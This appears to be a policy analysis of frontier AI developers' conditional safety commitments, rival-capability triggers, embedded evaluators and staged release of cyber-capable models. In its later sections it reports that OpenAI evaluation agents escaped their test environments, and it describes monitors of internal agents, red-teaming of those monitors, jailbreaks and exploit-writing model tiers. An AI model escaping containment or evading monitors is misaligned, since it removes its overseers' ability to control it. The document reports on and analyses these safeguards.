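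Intelligence agencies can look for things a developer finds hard to hide, such as its hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict large training runs. The proposal relies on leading developers needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would trace the chips through the supply chain, monitor electricity use, inspect suspicious sites and listen to whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

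Such methods could reveal a big training run but not how well the resulting model breaks into networks. They can also miss an efficient run like the one behind DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. A spy or an intercepted message might tell a government more, but the government might be unable to publish what it learned, as Clinton argued about foreign encryption. In that case, Laboratory A would have to take the government's word that the trigger had fired.

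### Models that never leave the company

All these sources are weakest on models that a company uses but doesn't release. A January 2025 post in METR's *Updates* argues that testing a model just before release isn't enough, because it can be dangerous before public deployment. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 gave an idea of how much outsiders could be missing.

METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company's staff were getting most of the help behind this acceleration from models that it had not released. METR identified three of them, which finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

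Anthropic's internal models show a change in its rate of progress that its public models alone did not reveal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi explains that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. An outsider who tested every Anthropic product on its release day could therefore have assessed the products correctly and still misjudged the company's progress.

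How much this matters depends on the trigger. Laboratory A's condition concerns publicly available models, so a rival's hidden model cannot fire it. That is reasonable when the danger is misuse by outsiders, who can't use a hidden model unless somebody steals it. But Laboratory A gets no warning, since a rival may have the capability for months and then release it in a day. Anthropic's clause on competitors is much harder to apply, because it depends on whether a rival has or will soon have a highly capable model. Someone checking that clause from public products would face the same difficulty as the American analysts of July 1949.

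### Three successes in ten runs

Suppose the rival's model is public and Laboratory A can test it under fair conditions. Ten runs will still often give the wrong answer. If p is the model's true success rate and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least 3 times in 10 is

P = 1 − [(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 + 45p²(1 − p)^8]

The three terms in the brackets are the chances of no successes, exactly one and exactly two. The 10 and the 45 count the ways one or two successes can fall among ten runs. For a model with a true success rate of 20 percent, the terms are 0.107, 0.268 and 0.302, which sum to 0.678. Such a model trips the wire about 32 percent of the time, though its true rate is well below the 30 percent Laboratory A had in mind. A model with a true rate of 40 percent gets two successes or fewer, and so fails to trip the wire, about 17 percent of the time.

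With more runs and the same 30 percent threshold, both errors shrink.

| Rule | Model at 20% trips it | Model at 30% trips it | Model at 40% fails to trip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32% | 62% | 17% |
| 9 of 30 | 13% | 57% | 9% |
| 30 of 100 | 1.1% | 54% | 1.5% |

A test of 100 runs almost always distinguishes a model with a 20 percent success rate from one with a 40 percent rate, but it is much less reliable for models near the 30 percent threshold. A model with a 25 percent success rate still trips the rule in about 15 percent of tests. A model at exactly 30 percent trips it in about half of tests, no matter how many runs each test has.

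AISI's April results show how much a ten-run rule depends on chance. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. If both models had been public, Mythos Preview's score would have fired Laboratory A's trigger and GPT-5.5's would not. Yet a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed in two or fewer runs in 38 percent of such tests, so one extra success is very little evidence that Mythos Preview was the better attacker.

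Testing more rivals also makes a false trigger more likely. If Laboratory A tests five public models that each have a true rate of 20 percent, the chance that at least one of them reaches 3 in 10 is 1 − 0.678^5, or about 86 percent. Laboratory A would probably release its model even though no rival had met the intended standard. Under the 100-run rule, the chance of this is about 5 percent. Retesting the same model after every update also raises the chance of a false trigger.

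Laboratory A could demand a higher score to avoid false triggers, but without more runs it would miss more real rivals. If it required 5 successes in 10, a model with a 20 percent success rate would fire the trigger only 3 percent of the time, but a model with a 40 percent rate would fail to fire it 63 percent of the time. To save money, testers could run ten attempts first and add ninety if the result was close. They would have to write that procedure down beforehand, because a tester who may keep adding runs can often stop when the score happens to suit them.

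Adding more runs reduces only the error due to chance. Suppose a rival's model succeeds 40 percent of the time with good tools but 20 percent of the time with the tools Laboratory A gives it. With a hundred runs, Laboratory A would wrongly conclude 99 times in 100 that the trigger had not fired, and the large sample would make that conclusion look reliable. The gap between Palisade's score on the hacking puzzles and earlier teams' scores suggests that errors of this size are realistic. The money for another ninety runs may be better spent on a second team that builds its own set-up.

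### Checking the holder

Rivals and customers also need to know whether Laboratory A is keeping its promise. They can see whom it sells to, but not whether it has tested its rivals or what its own newest model can do. If it had chosen a safeguard trigger, the evidence that the safeguards met the standard would be in its own files. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the same issue about a training-run delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026, since nobody outside the company had seen the original start date.

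In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to Infobae, they would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without editorial control. The company could delete sensitive information but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, although bank supervisors have legal powers that invited evaluators lack. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

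Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access, and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators should have no equity in the company and enough expertise to recognise how a test can go wrong. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some deletions, and cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

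In a separate study, which Anthropic arranged before the embedding began, METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks from mid-August analysing internal data, interviewing staff and comparing the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Nobody could have spotted this possible missed trigger from outside the company.

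Ajeya Cotra of METR, as quoted by thezvi, thought the findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy implied that the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic promised its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy. Inside access had given both sides much of the same data, but they could still disagree about whether the acceleration was "dramatic". A numerical threshold would have made that disagreement less likely.

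The public could check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and in the published version Anthropic deleted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could disclose that deletions had occurred and whether their findings depended on the deleted material, and could freely state their main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the deletions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

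This limit is less serious for a tripwire than it sounds, because outsiders can act on a statement that a threshold has or hasn't been crossed without knowing how Anthropic trains its models. They do need to trust the evaluator and know that it was free to report either result.

OpenAI has a narrower arrangement, under agreements it signed on 16 November with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo has a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in one large training run, which is less than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publicly disclose results for models that exist only inside the company.

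Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that weakens its conclusions. Critics, including three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, consider this a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the check that a promise about release would need.

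Evaluators can still test safeguards directly in a short engagement. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and a team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An evaluator could use the same method to judge whether a safeguard trigger has fired, as long as the developer had written down beforehand what the attackers must fail to do.

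An evaluator with access to several companies' internal models could tell Laboratory A whether any of the others had a model that passed the range test, which no outside source can do. It would not have to say which company or how it had built the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial precedent, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their internal models for it. Each company would have to agree to the disclosure, and even a yes or no might tell a competitor something valuable. Amodei has said that companies would need an antitrust waiver from the US government to coordinate the pace of development, and antitrust lawyers would probably want to review this arrangement too. None of the four companies is Chinese, so a "no" from the evaluator would not cover DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

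## Company promises that depend on competitors

An evaluator with access to several companies would be as useful to Anthropic as to Laboratory A, because part of Anthropic's safety policy depends on what its competitors have built and how safely they have built it. OpenAI's and Google's policies also depend partly on other developers, and Meta's does so indirectly. Each company judges its competitors itself, so much depends on how much evidence its policy requires.

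### Anthropic's three scenarios

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists three scenarios, each with a commitment. Two of the commitments can oblige Anthropic to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

Under its "Anthropic in the lead" clause, Anthropic delays such a model until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

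Starting this delay takes more evidence than ending it, because Anthropic must first have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 70 percent chance that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. That is hardly clear evidence, so Anthropic doesn't have to delay. If better information raises the figure to 95 percent, the delay begins, and it should continue even if the figure falls back to 70 percent, because Anthropic would still believe it was ahead. To end the delay, Anthropic doesn't have to show that a competitor has the capability, and the appendix doesn't require it to announce that its belief has changed.

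Under the clause's actual wording, the delay can end before any competitor has released a comparable model or even finished building one. Press accounts made the clause sound simpler. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, which would be an ordinary rival trigger like Laboratory A's.

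The case "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge that level, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.

The third scenario, "General upleveling", applies even without a highly capable model. If a competitor introduces a protection that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so. It doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime.

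The scenario about safe competitors applies only if all of them are safe. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors each have a highly capable model, and two of the competitors can show that theirs is safe but the third can't. Anthropic isn't in the lead, and not all its competitors are safe, so it has no obligation to delay. The blog Tech Trenches made the same complaint about a June 2026 pledge, under which, by its account, Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did. It expected that at least one rival never would, so Anthropic would never have to either.

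Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This differs from the marginal-risk argument about misuse, which is that a criminal who can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second. That argument does not apply to a model that its developer loses control of, which is dangerous whatever other models exist.

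Suppose the careless competitor's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has a separate 5 percent chance. The combined risk is 9.75 percent, and Anthropic could reduce it to 5 percent by holding back its model. If Anthropic goes ahead, its influence on the industry would have to eliminate the competitor's risk to bring the total down to the same 5 percent. If Anthropic's own model carried only a 1 percent risk, its influence would have to cut the competitor's risk from 5 percent to about 4, which is much more plausible. So the clause is reasonable only if Anthropic's models are considerably safer than those of the competitor it is worried about.

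Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives some reason to think Anthropic has this kind of influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. He adds that the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, but concedes that leading also speeds the field up. His evidence comes from his own hiring experience and concerns practices that are easy enough for competitors to copy.

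### When a model counts as highly capable

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The alternative test, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, is harder to define.

Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year to find a dramatic acceleration. In its example, computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. Two years of such growth in one would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because it does not necessarily double progress.

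Anthropic compares the rate with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic has changed this definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it ruled out cases in which the overall pace is constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. For example, if a chip shortage would have cut annual growth from 9-fold to 3-fold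 but AI tools kept it at 9-fold, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress (9 is 3 × 3), but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue without accelerating.

The scenarios themselves have stayed the same since February, but the two that can require a delay depend on the definition. When Anthropic narrowed the definition, it also narrowed those two scenarios.

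METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed helps explain why Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had passed the policy's threshold, but it differs from the doubling defined in the policy. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and compares progress with one year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The policy's threshold covers all capabilities, uses the fastest earlier stretch as its baseline and depends partly on whether further acceleration is likely.

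Even if Anthropic accepted that it had a highly capable model, the "Anthropic in the lead" case would probably not apply. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The policy does not define "soon", but if it means six months, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor would catch up within that period.

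Neither delay scenario covers biological weapons or hacking. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. The February policy dropped its references to cyber operations, which GovAI notes had only been under "active assessment" before. Appendix A therefore didn't require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, and it wouldn't require Laboratory A to withhold its hacking model either.

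### How the promise became conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the company's 2023 promise not to go ahead without adequate protections, which it grouped into AI Safety Levels.

Anthropic's promise was never quite unconditional. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its protections even without an emergency if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

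The rewrite reversed the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker protections and adopts stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because it then has no duty to add the strong protections that the old policy would have kept in place. This will probably be the usual case, since developers can see little of each other's unreleased models.

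Anthropic moved several of its earlier promises into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One was to meet Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. The company also dropped a threshold for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level.

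On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. The rewritten policy, which omitted the threshold, took effect two weeks later.

Anthropic gave this difficulty of measurement as one reason for the rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but it could hardly persuade them while it was unsure whether its own models had crossed one.

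Anthropic's two further reasons were that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company acting alone might be unable to implement some of the strictest protections. RAND says that its highest level of security is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

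Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it at length but acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from implied promises to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI, he stressed how much work the existing protections had taken and thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. GovAI also reports the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, because the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so could force a costly pause. The rewrite was consistent with Karnofsky's 2024 primer, which already allowed for an escape clause. He did not work at Anthropic when it made its original promises.

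### Objections to the rewrite

GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were rather negative about the policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, while keeping it would have shown that the company took the risks seriously. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies deployment would not have the same effect. The researchers also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

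They compared three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk even when that wasn't true. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought it had given up less than many critics believed.

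thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke its word in practice, but still held that the company had broken promises on which people had relied. In his view this would make it harder to trust Anthropic, and harder for laboratories and governments to coordinate. In a second post, thezvi described the new policy as a plan of action and not a set of commitments, because its main requirement is a "strong argument" and Anthropic can change the text at any time. He agreed with the policy analyst Peter Wildeford that if Anthropic didn't meet the standards it recommends for everyone, its experiment in governing itself would have largely failed.

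The argument about measurement is harder to reconcile with Appendix A than Anthropic acknowledges. The company gave up some of its fixed capability levels because it couldn't tell whether its own models had reached them, even though it had the weights, the training records and staff to run the tests. Its new promises require it to judge, without any of those advantages, whether competitors' models have reached a comparable level.

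Anthropic added some checks on itself. If it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its next Risk Report must compare its models and protections with theirs. The report must also explain the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. If the argument about competitors played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve.

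These rules make it harder for a few executives to relax the company's standards by pointing to a careless competitor. But Risk Reports appear only every three to six months, and Anthropic can remove sensitive passages if it discloses the removals. Williams and Freund objected that outside reviewers would see the reports only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic partly met this objection by letting the trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

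### OpenAI's clause on adjusting safeguards

OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, starts from strong protections and loosens them, much like Anthropic's old escape clause. The framework is OpenAI's policy on severe risks. It tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sorts dangerous capabilities into "High", which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", which could open new ones.

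OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if another leading developer develops or releases a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

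Under this wording, OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place when it is uncertain about a competitor, so its clause is stricter than Anthropic's present one. For biological weapons, Anthropic's promise is stricter. If a competitor sold a dangerous biology model without filters, Anthropic's promise to keep its own filters would still apply, while OpenAI could consider weakening its own.

Even if OpenAI must keep stronger safeguards than a competitor, the least careful developer determines how far OpenAI may lower its own, unless the condition about overall risk prevents it. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI requires an 8. If a competitor releases a comparable model with a 3, OpenAI could go down to 4. If another developer then releases one with a 1, OpenAI could go down to 2.

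A competitor's open-weight model is the extreme case. Users can remove its refusals, so its safeguards will almost never be comparable to those of a monitored service, and nearly any filter OpenAI kept would be more protective. If such a model reached the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI could confirm this fairly easily by downloading and testing it. Only the judgment about overall risk would then restrain OpenAI, and small increases in risk could add up because the company could judge each reduction in safeguards separately.

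### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's wording is the least specific. In the 2025 text of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company states that some protections are worth much less to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The text doesn't specify which capability would activate this condition or what evidence would be required, and it includes no duty to tell the public. It also leaves unclear what Google would do if one competitor stopped protecting its weights, or if five did.

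Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes the comparison in its definition of a dangerous model. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the framework lists, unless it could reduce the risk. If a competitor's public model already let people carry out the scenario, Meta's model might no longer do so uniquely. The restriction could then lapse without Meta loosening any rule, so it would have no adjustment to announce. This marginal-risk test works like a rival trigger, though its wording doesn't mention competitors.

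xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relies more on fixed limits for its own models. One of them is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making biological or chemical weapons. A competitor's release doesn't change that number. xAI could still decide to rewrite the limit after a competitor's release, as any of these companies could.

| Developer | Trigger | Evidence needed | Who decides | What changes | Public notice |
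|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead (2026) | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | None specified for ending the delay | Anthropic | Its duty to delay ends | Not required by the appendix |
| Anthropic, safe competitors (2026) | All relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk | Strong evidence | Anthropic | Its protections must match theirs | Not required by the appendix |
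| OpenAI (2025) | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | OpenAI | Safeguards for that capability may fall | Required |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | None specified | Google DeepMind | Its adoption of its own protocols | None specified |
| Meta (2025) | Its model no longer uniquely enables a catastrophe | Meta's own assessment | Meta | The duty to stop development | None specified |
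| xAI (2025) | None in its numerical limits | Tests of its own model | xAI | Nothing automatically | Not applicable |

### Whether a company has used its clause

As of the end of November 2026, no company appears to have announced that it had used one of these clauses. In the July policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it mainly worried about, in which a careful developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen.

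Anthropic did hold models back that autumn, but the reasons it gave were about its own safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also postponed a training run to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. Both delays worked like tripwires tied to safeguards, though Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

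OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so the absence of an announcement suggests that it has not made one under the clause. The absence is weaker evidence about the other companies, which could have made similar decisions while outsiders saw only a model released on schedule. Anthropic could have decided that it had no clear lead, and therefore no duty to delay. Google could have left a protocol unadopted because its competitors had done the same, and Meta could have classed a model as less dangerous because a similar one was already public.

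## How access widens in stages

When Anthropic paused the general release of new models in autumn 2026, its staff had been working for months with models that the public couldn't use. A developer can stop at several points between in-house use and publishing a model's weights, and each expansion of access requires different evidence.

### From internal use to open weights

Before giving outsiders access to a model, a developer needs to know that it can contain the model and detect misbehavior. OpenAI tightened these checks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that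 the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

A company can pause internal use immediately, as OpenAI did with much of its work on Astra in August, but it can't undo what an escaped model has done in someone else's systems.

Government testers, who may get the model next, measure what it can do and try to break its safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). OpenAI has described working with government testers to attack its protections against biological misuse and look for security holes in finished products. Developers give this access voluntarily, so they can withdraw it.

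Vetted defenders need the capability itself, so its holder has to check the people as well as the model. Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists the rules, which include background checks on an applicant's security history and ethical record, phishing-resistant logins, and a ban on sharing or reselling access. An organisation may admit only its internal security teams and must track their use. Google can close an account, but it can't take back an exploit that someone has already written using that access.

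General release of a hosted model depends on filters, and the developer has to show that the filters still work when users try to trick the model (jailbreaking). The developer can still switch the model off after release. Developers often offer a less restricted version at the same time to approved users, whose identity, purpose and account security they check. They can withdraw this version from one user without affecting the rest.

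Publishing a model's weights is the only step that nobody can reverse, so it calls for worst-case testing like OpenAI's for gpt-oss. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the weights of any of the restricted models described below.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began preparing for the vetted stage before it was needed. In December 2025 it reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models’ Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers*, the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, and it also planned to give defenders more capabilities than ordinary users.

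OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in which individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests refused, and a few organisations could use more permissive models. OpenAI had described the capability level and its planned response in advance, and it opened the pilot two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

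On 14 April, a week after that announcement, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and able to analyse compiled software without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this expansion with Anthropic's rollout to about 40 organisations. Anthropic's announcement may have affected the timing, but OpenAI already had the programme and said it was preparing for stronger models of its own.

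The two companies also disagreed about who should choose the defenders. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time.

In the same post, OpenAI argued that safeguards can't wait for a single future threshold, because people get stronger results from existing models by giving them better tools and more computing time. A rival's model could therefore reach Laboratory A's threshold months after the rival released it, with no new version to prompt another test.

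OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access to GPT-5.5 that OpenAI was offering by 7 May. The test request was to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, so that a defender could check a repair. The default model refused and offered a scanner or detection rules instead. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack and used it to break into a test service.

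OpenAI said it did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The models differed mainly in which requests they would carry out. That is another reason for Laboratory A to test the public version.

OpenAI expected to widen access as it got better at verifying people and organisations, limiting them to approved uses and detecting misuse. It set no score or date for this, so it has to judge for itself when these protections are good enough. Its account security rules were more specific. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger login protection, but organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing.

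### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners. A senior product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. Anthropic had said that release depended on better safeguards, but it had not quantified that condition.

The government order came three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the letter barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026).

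Anthropic said it couldn't reliably apply a nationality rule in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

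The episode shows that a developer can reverse the general release of a hosted model within hours, but can cut off a particular group of users only if it can already check who belongs to that group. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

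A jailbreak is especially serious when the public and restricted products share one model. Fable 5's filters separated ordinary users from the abilities that Glasswing partners had, so a user who got past them would effectively have moved up a stage without vetting. If the public version is a weaker model, a jailbreak exposes only what that model can do.

When the government began to relax the order, Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, because the government was willing to rely on who the users were.

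### Astra and Argon

OpenAI had defined its next trigger well before August. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that staff concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls.

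Acting when a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability gives the kind of buffer Karnofsky recommended for if-then commitments. But controls at the internal stage were already failing. OpenAI's evaluation agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. On 18 August, OpenAI said that its framework was no longer broad enough and that it would revise it.

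Neither August announcement specified a score or date at which the restriction would end. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical at the start of September and began releasing it about four weeks after the first warning. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Partners in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, such as Cisco, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, were to get early access to a less restricted version with stronger cyber abilities.

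Google also staged the release of Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. It gave vetted Fairwind partners and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google was still using early testers' feedback to adjust the guardrails for everyone else. Google planned to admit paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan next, but gave no date for broad availability, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

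On 13 October, after a 13-day wait, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google also extended Fairwind, which had started with more than 650 partners, to hundreds more.

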